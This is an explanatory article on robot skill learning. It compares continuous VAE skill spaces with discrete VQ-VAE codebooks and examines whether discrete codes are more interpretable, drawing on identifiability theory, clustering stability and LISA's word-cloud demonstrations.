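# Are discrete robot skills easier to interpret than continuous ones?

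## How robots learn skills as continuous or discrete codes

A robot skill is a short, reusable stretch of behaviour, such as pulling a handle or turning a tap, that a larger control program can call up when a task requires it. Researchers train neural networks to extract skills from recordings of robots, usually without anyone marking where one skill ends and the next begins. The network represents each skill as a vector of numbers, called the latent, and the two main designs differ in which vectors they allow. A continuous design allows any point in the skill space, while a discrete design allows only the vectors on a finite list, called the codebook. Each entry in the codebook is a code with an index number. Papers that use codebooks often say that people can read the codes, so an engineer could learn, for example, that code 7 opens a drawer. Whether that is true, and whether continuous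 skills are any harder to read, depends a good deal on how the two designs work.

### Why long tasks need skills

The simulated robot-arm tests in *What Does a Skill Vocabulary Cost?* (Li, Blank and colleagues, 2026) allow up to 600 time steps per task, and the controller must output an action at each one. A controller that learns one action at a time has trouble with sequences this long because small errors accumulate, and a reward that arrives only at the end gives little information about which of several hundred actions led to it.

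Skills reduce the number of decisions a robot has to make. If each decision covers ten steps, a 600-step task needs 60 decisions. *OPAL* (Ajay, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes another benefit for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try things out. Every skill imitates something in the recordings, so a controller that acts through skills stays close to behaviour for which it has data. In the paper's example, the recordings show wandering through a maze. No single recording shows the route needed for a new task, but together they include walking forward, left, right and backward. A program that has already learned these skills can focus on navigation.

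Instructions also tend to combine separate behaviours. Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues (2022), in *LISA*, split the command "pull the handle and move black mug right" into two behaviours that could each recur in other commands. A robot's small training set may include both behaviours without including that combination.

Two networks control the robot. The high-level policy takes in the current state, plus the instruction if there is one, and outputs a skill. At each time step, the low-level policy takes in that skill and the current state and outputs an action. The skill stays the same for a fixed number of time steps, called the horizon ($H$), and then the high-level policy chooses again. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Skills* (Qiao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses $H = 10$ and a list of 16 skills in all its benchmark tests.

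Skills with a fixed horizon are slightly awkward to name. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020) uses a fixed horizon because it lets skill learning scale, and leaves skills of flexible length to later work. The movements that people have words for vary in length. In an example from *QueST* (Mete, Xue and colleagues, 2024), lifting a pot and placing it on a stove involves reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, each with its own duration. A ten-step slice might hold half a reach, or the end of a reach and the start of a grasp. No short name fits such a slice well, whether its code is continuous or discrete.

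The high-level policy often learns from relabelled recordings. Qiao and colleagues, for instance, first train the skills, then cut every recording into ten-step segments and run each segment through the trained encoder. They treat the resulting skill index as a single action and use the sum of discounted rewards within the segment as its reward. Ajay and colleagues do much the same with continuous latents.

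### A continuous skill space

Continuous skill spaces usually come from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a kind of network that Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. For skills, the input is a segment of a recording, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H, a_H)$, where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the robot took.

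The encoder takes the segment and outputs two vectors, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which define a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over the skill space. The network samples the latent from this distribution by computing $z = \mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise from a standard Gaussian and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Because all the randomness is in $\varepsilon$, training can still compute how a small change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would change $z$. The decoder then takes $z$ and the current state and outputs a probability distribution over actions. After training, the decoder serves as the low-level policy.

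Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z)\right] + \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z \mid \tau)$ is the encoder's Gaussian for the segment, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over latents drawn from it. The decoder is $\pi$, and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, z)$ is the probability it gives to the recorded action. The prior $p(z)$ is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation one in every dimension. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and the number $\beta$ sets its weight. The first term falls as the decoder gets better at reproducing the recorded actions. The KL term grows as the encoder's cloud departs from the prior, and for Gaussians it has a simple form, with $j$ running over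 the dimensions of the latent:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j} \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

A dimension with $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ for every segment adds nothing to the KL penalty and carries no information about which segment was encoded. A dimension with $\mu_j = 1$ and $\sigma_j = 0.5$ adds about 0.82. Encoding differences between segments therefore increases the penalty, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty counts in the training loss. The sampling noise also tends to make neighbouring points produce similar behaviour, because the decoder has to reproduce a segment's actions from any point drawn from that segment's distribution.

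The loss above follows *Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skills* (2021), where the decoder receives the state at every step. The earlier model by Pertsch and colleagues rebuilds the whole action sequence from $z$ alone. If the decoder also depends on the state, the same $z$ can produce quite different joint movements from two starting positions, so any constant meaning has to lie in something more general, such as the direction of travel or the object that ends up moving. Ajay and colleagues instead change the prior, using a network to predict it from the first state of the segment. They also point out that if one fixed policy could have produced all the recordings, a VAE's decoder can ignore $z$ and still reach the best possible score, which leaves a skill space where every point does the same thing.

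### A codebook of skills

van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, changed the middle of this machine. In their vector-quantised VAE, or VQ-VAE, the encoder outputs a single vector $z_e$, and the network replaces it with the nearest of $K$ codebook vectors $e_1, \ldots, e_K$:

$$k = \arg\min_{j} \, \| z_e - e_j \|_2^2$$

The index $k$ is the code, and the decoder receives only $e_k$. This replacement step is quantisation.

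Suppose the codebook has three entries, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder outputs (0.7, 0.2) for some segment. The squared distance is $0.7^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.53$ to the first entry, $0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.13$ to the second and $0.7^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.13$ to the third, so the network picks the second entry and the decoder receives (1, 0). An encoder output of (0.9, −0.3) would get the same entry, so the decoder could distinguish the two segments only through the state. But (0.45, 0.2) and (0.55, 0.2) get different codes even though they are close together, because the border between the first two entries is where the first coordinate equals 0.5.

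The lookup makes the encoder hard to train with gradient-based methods. A tiny change in the encoder's output almost never changes which entry is nearest, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the encoder is zero nearly everywhere. The usual remedy is the straight-through gradient, which copies the gradient at the decoder's input, $e_k$, unchanged to the encoder's output, $z_e$. According to *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021), this gives the encoder biased gradient estimates but still works.

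Copying the gradient past the codebook leaves the entries themselves with nothing to learn from, so the loss gains two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VQ}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, e_k) + \| \mathrm{sg}[z_e] - e_k \|_2^2 + \beta_c \, \| z_e - \mathrm{sg}[e_k] \|_2^2$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat whatever is in the brackets as a constant. The first term is reconstruction, as before. The second is the codebook loss, which moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's output. The third is the commitment loss, which moves the encoder's output towards the entry and keeps it from drifting between entries; its weight $\beta_c$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ of the VAE. van den Oord and colleagues used $\beta_c = 0.25$ and got similar results anywhere between 0.1 and 2.0. (Their printed equation lacks the minus sign on the first term, which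 a loss to be minimised needs.)

In the example, both distance terms start at 0.13 before weighting. One gradient step of size 0.1 on the codebook loss moves the entry from (1, 0) to (0.94, 0.04), partway toward the encoder's output. Over many segments, each entry settles near the middle of the outputs assigned to it. Garg and colleagues compare this process to k-means, a standard clustering method. Each code therefore stands for a cluster of segments, and its index number is arbitrary.

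With a uniform prior over the $K$ codes, the KL term equals $\log K$ whatever the encoder does, so training can ignore it. For 16 skills, this is four bits, the most information that one choice of code can carry.

The papers give the encoder different inputs, so their clusters group different things. In Garg and colleagues' LISA, a skill predictor takes in the instruction and the observations so far, and its output goes through the lookup. The low-level policy never receives the instruction, so it gets information about the command only through the code. *Discrete Latent Plans via Semantic Skill Abstractions* (Jiang, Wang and Lu, 2025) presents LADS, which instead encodes the next $H$ steps of the recording. Its high-level policy learns to predict the resulting index, and a further training term ties the sequence of codes to the instruction. Qiao and colleagues use no language. Their codes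 group stretches of states and actions, and a person has to add any verbal labels afterwards.

### Larger codebooks and sequences of codes

A VQ-VAE may end up using only a few of its codes, a failure called codebook collapse. *Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case in which an image model with 4,096 codes used only 0.78% of them, or about 32, after the researchers switched off the procedure that recycles unused codes. For robot skills, *STAR* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) attributes collapse to the straight-through gradient, which, according to the paper, gives every segment under one code the same update, however much the segments differ.

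A single list also has to grow very fast to describe its input more precisely. *SoundStream* (2021), a paper on audio compression, calculates that a plain quantiser would need $2^{80}$ vectors to reach its target quality. Residual quantisation avoids this by using several small codebooks in turn, each encoding what the previous one left over. In the example above, choosing (1, 0) leaves a remainder of (−0.3, 0.2). If a second codebook contains (−0.25, 0.25), the two entries add up to (0.75, 0.25), and the squared error drops from 0.13 to 0.005. Two codebooks of 16 entries each give 256 combinations. The robot system in *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (2024) uses two layers, the first for coarse groups of actions and the second for fine detail. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) puts a residual quantiser in front of the same decoder that its continuous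 models use, so the rest of the architecture can stay the same when the latent changes.

Finite scalar quantisation produces discrete codes by rounding, without a learned codebook. The encoder outputs a few numbers, a squashing function bounds each of them, and the network rounds each to the nearest whole number. With three numbers and three levels (−1, 0 and 1), there are $3^3 = 27$ possible codes. For example, an output of (0.7, 0.2, −1.5) becomes (0.60, 0.20, −0.91) after a tanh function and (1, 0, −1) after rounding. Mentzer and colleagues found that image models trained this way use nearly all their codes without any auxiliary loss. Roboticists have also adopted the method, and Mete and colleagues use it in QueST to turn a chunk of actions into a sequence of codes. They write that "individual codes do not represent anything meaningful" and that only a sequence stands for a particular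 motion. So even with a discrete method, a person may have to interpret a sequence of codes rather than a single one.

Recent systems also change what the codes have to capture. *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kilic, Drexel and colleagues, 2026) trains a code to predict where the robot will be after the chunk, given where it is now, so that skills differ by their effects. A separate controller then learns to carry out each code. *ARP* (2026) keeps reconstruction and adds a loss that aligns the latents with camera images to make them semantically consistent. In nearly all these designs, as Li, Blank and colleagues point out, a code becomes a motion only through a learned decoder. The codebook entry itself is a row of numbers, like a point in a continuous space.

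### Test environments

Most of the evidence on readable skills comes from simulation, and five environments recur.

- BabyAI is a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions about doors, balls and other objects; it involves navigation and no robot arm.
- LOReL is a simulated manipulation environment with instructions such as "open drawer and turn faucet right".
- Franka Kitchen has a simulated arm with seven joints that opens a microwave, switches on a stove or slides a cabinet door, and its standard dataset holds 400 sequences that people recorded by remote control.
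- AntMaze puts a four-legged robot with eight joints in a maze, with a reward only for reaching the goal.
- LIBERO is a collection of language-labelled manipulation tasks, of which LIBERO-90 contains 90 and LIBERO-LONG contains ten longer ones, each made of two tasks from the 90.

AntMaze comes with no instructions, so the only way to name one of its codes is to watch what the robot does.

### The claim that codes are readable

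Garg and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their learned skills "can easily be interpreted by humans". They wanted readable skills so that people could see which behaviours a model performs well or poorly and, in robotic surgery or autonomous driving, decide which skills may run.

Later papers explicitly compare discrete codes with continuous ones. Jiang and colleagues write that earlier groups, including Garg's, chose discrete plans because these offer "better controllability and interpretability compared to continuous representations". They give this as the reason for a design choice but do not measure it. Their own system completed tasks better than earlier ones, but that does not show that its skills are easier to interpret. Qiao and colleagues write that the interpretability of individual continuous skills "remains elusive", and that a discrete space enables each skill "to be associated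 with a distinct semantic meaning". They support this mainly with pictures of what the robot does under each code.

Discrete skills could plausibly be easier to interpret, because a person can run each of 16 codes from a few dozen starting positions and write down what happens, whereas a continuous space has no list to work through. Jiang and colleagues also argue that skills are naturally categories, since "open drawer" and "pick up kettle" are different things with little in between. Codebooks also have advantages unrelated to interpretability. Kilic and colleagues note that a policy is easier to optimise over a finite set of choices. And when some recordings show the drawer being opened first and others show the tap being turned first, a policy that assigns probabilities to codes can keep both options, while one that predicts a single vector may predict something between them. A group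 can therefore have good reasons to use a codebook without ever checking whether people can interpret it. Mentzer and colleagues did a small check on images and found no evidence that a particular code represents a fixed visual concept.

Part of the difficulty is that "interpretable" covers several things, and a code can have some of them without the rest. A code that fully deserved the word would have these five properties:

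1. Consistency: the robot does the same kind of thing each time the code is active.
2. Distinctness: what the robot does under one code differs from what it does under the others.
3. Control: when a person sets the code by hand, the robot carries out the behaviour that the code's name promises.
4. Stability: after retraining from a different random starting point, or seed, a code with the same meaning turns up again, even if its index number has changed.
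5. Predictability: a person who knows which code is active can say in advance what the robot will do.

None of the five properties requires a codebook. A point or region in a continuous space could have them too, so a fair comparison has to judge discrete and continuous skills by the same properties.

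## Theory: can quantisation give a skill a fixed meaning?

Stability has the most mathematical theory behind it of the five properties. A model is identifiable if the data determine it, usually up to some harmless change such as renumbering. If a skill model is not identifiable, an engineer can retrain it, get the same score and find that the skills now mean something else. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) warn in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* that without identifiability, small changes to the data or settings may produce wildly different models.

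### The case for a finite list

A person can inspect every entry in a codebook. In a continuous space of eight dimensions, trying just three values along each dimension takes $3^8 = 6{,}561$ settings, and the interesting behaviour may not lie on that grid.

A codebook also limits how much information about a segment reaches the decoder. When thousands of segments have to share 16 codes, the reconstruction loss is lowest if the segments under one code call for similar actions. Garg and colleagues expect this bottleneck to make the network in LISA reuse codes across commands. The loss compares actions, though, and ten steps of pulling a drawer may involve almost the same joint movements as ten steps of dragging a mug. A person would want separate codes for the two, but a second code would reduce the loss very little.

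The third argument is that a codebook stops the high-level policy from choosing a point between skills. A policy that outputs continuous latents can choose a point that no training segment produced, perhaps halfway between "open drawer" and "turn tap", and nobody knows in advance what the decoder will do with it. This advantage is a matter of degree, because a VAE's sampling noise and KL term help to fill the gaps, and a codebook can contain unused entries on which the decoder never trained. It also affects whether a skill works more than whether anyone can name it.

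### Why the axes of a continuous space have no fixed meaning

It would be convenient if one axis of a skill space stood for direction and another for speed. An ordinary VAE gives no reason to expect this. Take a two-dimensional latent $z$ with the standard Gaussian prior, and let $R$ be a rotation by 45 degrees. The prior is a round cloud, so $Rz$ has the same distribution as $z$. Now give the decoder the rotated latents, but have it turn them back first:

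$$\pi'(a \mid s, z') = \pi(a \mid s, R^{-1}z')$$

The new model produces the same actions with the same probabilities. If the first axis used to control direction, each axis now controls a mixture of direction and speed.

The KL penalty does not prevent the rotation either. Suppose the encoder gives a segment the mean (1, 0) and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both dimensions. The two dimensions add 0.82 and 0.32 to the penalty, for a total of 1.14. After the rotation, the mean is (0.71, 0.71) and each dimension adds 0.57, so the total is still 1.14. The match is exact because the noise is equal in both directions. A standard encoder can only output noise that lines up with the axes, so when the noise is unequal, some rotations fit slightly worse. This mildly favours certain axes, but for reasons unrelated to what a person would call direction or speed.

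*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the problem extends well beyond Gaussians. Its theorem is about disentangled representations, in which each dimension tracks one underlying factor of the data. The theorem assumes that the latent $z$ has a probability density and at least two dimensions, all statistically independent, and that the learner sees only the observations. It places no restriction on how latents produce observations. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, yet at almost every value of $z$, changing any one coordinate of $z$ changes every coordinate of $f(z)$.

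Such a map is easy to build for a uniform distribution on a square, which is not symmetric under rotation. The map converts each coordinate to a Gaussian scale, rotates the result by 45 degrees and converts back. On the Gaussian scale, 0.84 becomes 1, because 84% of a standard Gaussian lies below 1, and 0.5 becomes 0. The point (0.84, 0.5) therefore goes to (1, 0), then to (0.71, 0.71), and ends at (0.76, 0.76). The mapped points still fill the square evenly, but each new coordinate mixes the two original ones. A decoder that first undoes the map will generate the same data, so a learner trained only on the data cannot determine which latent space is the original. If its representation is disentangled with respect to one, it is entangled with respect to the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this holds even with infinite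 data, so more recordings would not help.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that favours one solution. Locatello and colleagues therefore also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, with 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels.

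A continuous skill space can still be meaningful. A rotation preserves distances, so a cluster of drawer-opening segments remains a cluster with the same neighbours. Kivva and colleagues show that the data determine the decoder of a plain VAE up to a rotation or reflection, provided the decoder is continuous, one-to-one and piecewise affine (built from flat pieces, as networks with the common ReLU activation are). Under those assumptions only the choice of axes is arbitrary, so a fair comparison sets a code against a region of the continuous space rather than a single axis.

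### Whether the data determine the groups

Locatello and colleagues' theorem does not apply to a codebook, because a finite set of codes has no density. It therefore leaves open whether quantisation can give a skill a fixed meaning. The arbitrary numbering of the codes, at least, is harmless, since a person can match the codes from two runs by the behaviour they produce and list the new meanings.

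A different grouping would be more serious. In *Clustering stability* (2010), von Luxburg describes four clusters at the corners of a square. An algorithm that has to make two groups can split the square horizontally or vertically, and both splits are reasonable. Similarly, if a robot has two codes, one run could separate drawer movements from tap movements while the next separates pushing from pulling, and renumbering the codes would not make the two dictionaries match.

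Mathematicians avoid this problem by restricting what a single group can look like. In the main model of Kivva and colleagues, the latents in each hidden group $u$ follow a Gaussian distribution, and a piecewise affine decoder turns them into data. If the decoder does not fold the latent space onto itself too badly, the data determine both the groups and the latents, even when the number of groups is unknown, up to an affine map (a rotation, stretch or shift) of the latent space. The condition on folding is necessary. For example, if the decoder takes the absolute value, clusters centred at −1 and 1 produce identical data, so a set of clusters centred at −2, −1 and 3 produces the same data as a set centred at −2, 1 and 3, even though no affine map turns one set into the other.

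The group also tested the idea with ten training runs on images of handwritten digits. The average correlation between the learned latent spaces was between 0.69 and 0.94, depending on the measure and the activation function. This is encouraging, but well short of the perfect agreement the theory would allow.

Kivva and colleagues call a discrete VAE "a mixture model in disguise", which brings the theorem fairly close to skill codebooks, but it does not cover them. The guarantee concerns the best possible fit to data that really came from such a mixture. VQ-VAE training minimises a different loss in small steps, and it will divide up any data, including data with no groups.

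In robot skills, a code's meaning can also vary with the robot's state, because the decoder receives both. Suppose code 7 opens a drawer and code 8 turns a tap, and the decoder then swaps the two codes only when the arm is in the left half of the workspace. If the encoder and the high-level policy make the same swap, the robot behaves exactly as before and the reconstruction loss does not change, but code 7 now opens the drawer on one side of the table and turns the tap on the other. This is the discrete counterpart of the rotation, and it makes the codes harder to interpret than renumbering does because no single list of meanings holds across the whole table. A smooth network may have difficulty learning such a swap, but the loss does not penalise it.

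The nearest theory on this comes from work on time series that switch between regimes, such as a dancer moving between steps. Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li proved identifiability for a class of models of such series in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (2023). Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues extended the result to switches that depend on the current state in *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026). The extension suits robots, where a grasp ends because the hand has reached the handle. Identifiability here means that any two models that fit the data perfectly must have the same regimes up to renumbering. Part of the proof shows that the renumbering is the same in every state, which rules out the swap at the middle of the table.

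The assumptions are demanding. In some part of the state space, the system has to be more likely to stay in its regime than to leave it. Each regime needs a stretch of movement in which every step clearly fits it better than any other regime. The average next step within a regime has to vary very smoothly with the state, and where regimes have equally noisy movements, no regime's average step may be a blend of the others'. The paper's example, a ball that bounces around a box with one of four fixed diagonal velocities, easily meets these assumptions. A robot that opens drawers and turns taps might come close. A robot that reaches anywhere on a table would not, since a reach to the middle is more or less a blend of reaches to either side. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) covers movements that depend on several earlier steps, without further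 assumptions about the pattern of switching. But the robot systems described earlier don't fit any of these models to their data. They cut recordings into fixed windows and train a quantiser. The theorems therefore describe data that contains stable skills, but don't guarantee that a codebook will find them.

### Quantising each dimension separately

Some of the theory that people might cite for codebooks concerns a different kind of quantisation. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) starts from continuous factors and aims to recover only a coarse value for each. Suppose reaching movements vary in speed and distance. With speed thresholds at 0.5 and 2.0, a speed of 1.3 gets the value 1 and a speed of 3 gets the value 2. The theorem assumes that the data become abruptly more or less common at such thresholds, and that the speed thresholds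 are the same at every distance. These jumps form a grid, and no smooth distortion of the data with a smooth inverse can erase them. A learner that finds a representation with such a grid has therefore found the right cells, though it may have swapped the factors or reversed the order of a factor's values.

This result avoids Locatello and colleagues' impossibility by giving up precision and assuming the jumps, and it does not require the factors to be independent. It does not cover a single codebook of whole skills, and the paper explicitly excludes factors that are discrete to begin with. In a later workshop paper, *Quantized Disentanglement*, Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues write that turning the principle into a practical training criterion "remains challenging".

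*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) gives the best experimental evidence that quantisation helps interpretation, and it too quantises each dimension separately. Its autoencoder has a different list of ten numbers for each dimension, and a latent combines one number from each list. An unusually strong penalty on large weights also pushes the network towards simple solutions. The intuition is that when a network has to build many latents from a few reusable values, the simplest solution is to give each value a constant meaning.

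They tested this on four sets of images with known factors, such as object shape and wall colour. They measured modularity, the extent to which each latent dimension carries information about only one factor, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Model | Latent | Average modularity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | continuous | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | continuous | 0.59 |
| VQ-VAE | discrete, one shared codebook of vectors | 0.58 |
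| Hsu and colleagues' model | discrete, one list of numbers per dimension | 0.76 |
| The same with one shared list of numbers | discrete | 0.68 |
| The same without the weight penalty | discrete | 0.63 |

Most skill papers use the VQ-VAE's quantiser, but the VQ-VAE did no better than the β-VAE, a continuous VAE with a heavier KL term. So discreteness alone cannot explain the improvement, which depended on how the discrete values were organised and on the weight penalty. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) also reports that quantising single numbers balances disentanglement and reconstruction better than quantising vectors.

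Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the factors in their benchmarks are themselves discrete, which may favour a discrete model, and they write that "we do not understand why our method performs as well as it does". The lesson for robots is probably that a skill should combine several dimensions, such as one for the object and another for the direction. The closest thing in current skill learning is finite scalar quantisation, which rounds each number separately, although Mete and colleagues found no meaning in its individual codes. If each value keeps its meaning whatever the others are, a person can inspect the values separately instead of every combination. For one image set with nine factors, the model uses 18 dimensions of ten values each, so there would be a manageable 180 values to inspect rather than $10^{18}$ combinations.

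### Where behaviour varies smoothly

Quantisation divides a continuous space into cells much as k-means does, whether or not the space has natural divisions. Suppose a robot reaches in every direction on a flat table equally often, and the codebook has four entries. The average squared error is lowest when each code covers a quarter of the circle of directions, or 90 degrees. With directions written as points on a circle of radius 1, that error is 0.19. Rotating all four borders together doesn't change it, because the directions are spread evenly.

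Suppose one run puts its borders at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees, so that its codes mean right, up, left and down. A second run puts them at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and its codes mean up-right, up-left, down-left and down-right. Each code in the first run overlaps two codes in the second by 45 degrees each, so even with the best matching of codes, the two runs agree on only half the movements. If the borders fall at random, two runs will agree on 75% of movements on average, but any two runs could agree on only half.

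Within either run, the codes have consistency, distinctness and control. Every reach under the first run's "right" code goes within 45 degrees of right, and a video of the four codes would convince most viewers that each has a clear meaning. But the codes lack stability. Adding more codes does not fix this, because with 16 codes a shift of half a cell still halves the agreement. The shift matters less, though, since half a cell is then only about 11 degrees.

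The outcome changes if the data have gaps. Suppose the robot reaches only towards four drawers, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and always to within 20 degrees of one of them. The border between the first two drawers can then lie anywhere from 20 to 70 degrees without moving any reach into another group. Borders at 22 and 67 degrees are 45 degrees apart, as before, but they produce identical groups.

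Research on clustering makes the same point in general form. The minimal matching distance, which von Luxburg uses to compare two clusterings of the same $n$ points, is the calculation from the circle:

$$d(C, C') = \min_{\rho} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[C(x_i) \neq \rho(C'(x_i))\right]$$

Here $C(x_i)$ is the group of point $x_i$, $\rho$ runs over all renumberings of the groups, and the bracket counts 1 for every point on which the clusterings disagree. The distance between the two circle runs is 0.5. For an idealised k-means that always finds the best solution, the average distance between runs on fresh samples shrinks to zero as the data grow, provided that there is only one best solution. It does not shrink to zero if several solutions are equally good, and the even circle has infinitely many best solutions. Even with a single best solution, results on finite samples tend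 to vary when a border between groups runs through a region with many points, because a small shift in the border then moves many points into a different group.

Actual k-means starts from random positions and can get stuck, which gives runs another reason to disagree. With two well-separated clusters on a line and a sensible start, two centres reliably find one cluster each. With three centres, one cluster has to be split, and each is split in about half the runs. If the clusters are equally large and the splits are even, two runs that split different clusters agree on only half the points, just as on the circle. So a codebook with somewhat too many entries can be unstable even when the behaviours are perfectly distinct. A codebook with too few entries may be stable or unstable, depending on details of the data. Even if it is stable, one code may cover two behaviours that a person would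 keep apart, so stability is not enough for readability. According to von Luxburg, these conclusions hold for perhaps ten clusters rather than a hundred. In skill learning, Qiao and colleagues use 16 codes, near the lower figure, while Garg and colleagues use 100 in one of their experiments.

Unlike k-means, a skill network learns its encoder along with the codebook. This can help if training separates different behaviours. But the commitment loss also pulls the encoder's outputs towards the codebook entries, and it would do so even for reaches spread evenly around a circle. A plot of the latents could then show four tight clusters even though the movements have no gaps between them, so anyone looking for natural groups should also examine the behaviour.

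### How much a code can carry

A choice among four codes carries at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the robot holds the code for ten steps, those 2 bits are all that the high-level policy contributes to ten steps of movement. Everything else has to come from the state or from chance. Write $b$ for the behaviour over the ten steps, $s$ for the starting state, $k$ for the code, and $H(b \mid s)$ for the uncertainty about the behaviour, in bits, that remains once the state is known. Then

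$$H(b \mid s, k) \;\geq\; H(b \mid s) - 2$$

A person who knows the state and the code can fully predict the behaviour only if the state alone leaves at most 2 bits of uncertainty about it, equivalent to four equally likely options.

Suppose a robot arm in a kitchen has eight equally common behaviours, four possible only at the left end of the counter and four only at the right. The arm's position supplies one bit and the code supplies two, so four codes are enough to reproduce every behaviour perfectly. But each code then stands for two behaviours. Code 3 might open the microwave when the arm is on the left and switch on the stove when it is on the right. There are $4! = 24$ ways to pair the left-hand behaviours with the right-hand ones, and they all reproduce the recordings equally well, so training with a new seed could easily produce a different pairing. Someone who tested code 3 only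 on the left would give it a name that is wrong on the right. With eight codes, each behaviour could have its own, although the reconstruction loss doesn't require this.

Small continuous latents have the same difficulty. The average KL penalty of a VAE is an upper limit on the information in its latent, so a penalty of 1.39 nats ($\log 4$) allows at most 2 bits. The designer of a codebook sets a hard limit in advance, whereas the limit for a VAE emerges from training.

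### When a code could keep its meaning

Quantisation is most likely to give skills a fixed meaning when the behaviours fall into separate groups and the codebook has about as many entries as there are groups. The commands in LOReL, such as closing a drawer or turning a tap, seem fairly close to this. Walking in AntMaze is harder to judge, because a legged robot can head in any direction, but corridors at right angles may leave gaps between the common directions. In both cases, cutting the behaviour into fixed windows makes the groups less distinct, because a window that spans two movements falls between their groups.

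The behaviours also need to differ in the same way wherever the robot is, or the recordings need to link one place to another. In the kitchen example, a few recordings of a single smooth movement from the left end of the counter to the right would make the network more likely to use one code for both parts of the movement. Without such links, the architecture and the random seed determine which behaviours at the two ends share a code.

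Side information can help give a code a fixed meaning when the recordings alone are not enough. Kivva and colleagues describe earlier work that achieves identifiability by observing an extra variable, chosen so that the latent dimensions are independent given its value. Locatello and colleagues also conclude that researchers should be explicit about the supervision they use. For robots, the obvious candidate is the instruction. If a training signal ties codes to words, and the codebook is large enough, training penalises using the same code to open the microwave on the left and switch on the stove on the right, because the words differ. Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view from experiments with a game-playing agent in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*. They argue that vector quantisation alone places too few constraints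 on what a code stands for, and suggest adding some form of semantic alignment.

Instructions help fix the meaning of codes only as far as they vary. If "open drawer" and "turn faucet right" always occur in the same command, the robot cannot tell from the words which of two codes belongs to which movement. It needs to have seen each phrase combined with others. Words are also coarse. "Turn faucet right" covers both a small nudge and a full turn, so within that command the borders between codes are as arbitrary as they were on the circle.

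## Demonstrations: word clouds, replays and plots

Most papers that call skill codes readable support the claim by displaying some of the codes and naming them. The display may be a cloud of words from the instructions, a replay of the robot's movements or a map of the latent space. Garg and colleagues used word displays for LISA, and later groups followed their procedure closely.

### How LISA ties codes to words

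LISA's skill predictor and low-level policy are both small transformers, a type of network that processes sequences. The predictor receives the instruction as one vector per word from a pre-trained language model and outputs 16 numbers for the codebook lookup. Each code applies for ten steps.

Garg and colleagues train both networks together. One loss compares the predicted actions with the recorded ones, and the other is the commitment loss. Neither trains the codes to reproduce the instruction. The design doesn't need such a loss, because the low-level policy never receives the instruction and can distinguish an opening command from a closing one only through the code or by guessing from the scene. If the robot obeys commands at all, its codes will almost certainly correlate with words, but that correlation doesn't show whether each code stands for one behaviour.

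To make a heat map or a word cloud, the group runs the trained robot on each test instruction and records every code it uses. They then credit every word of the instruction to each of those codes, because the data doesn't link particular words to particular codes. They call this "the best we can do" and accept that the plots can be noisy. In the main heat maps, each column is a code, each row is a word, and a cell's brightness shows the word's share of all the words credited to that code. A word cloud shows the words for a single code, with the most common in the largest type.

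Suppose one code closes the drawer and another turns the faucet. The robot receives "close drawer" ten times and "close drawer, turn faucet right" ten times. The drawer code is active in all 20 episodes, so its word cloud counts "close" and "drawer" 20 times each and the other three words ten times each, which gives roughly the right idea. The faucet code is active only in the ten episodes with the longer instruction, so its cloud shows all five words at the same size, and a reader can't tell that the code turns the faucet. Ten more episodes with "turn faucet right" alone would make those three words stand out. How clearly a word cloud shows what a code does therefore depends on the test instructions as well as on the code.

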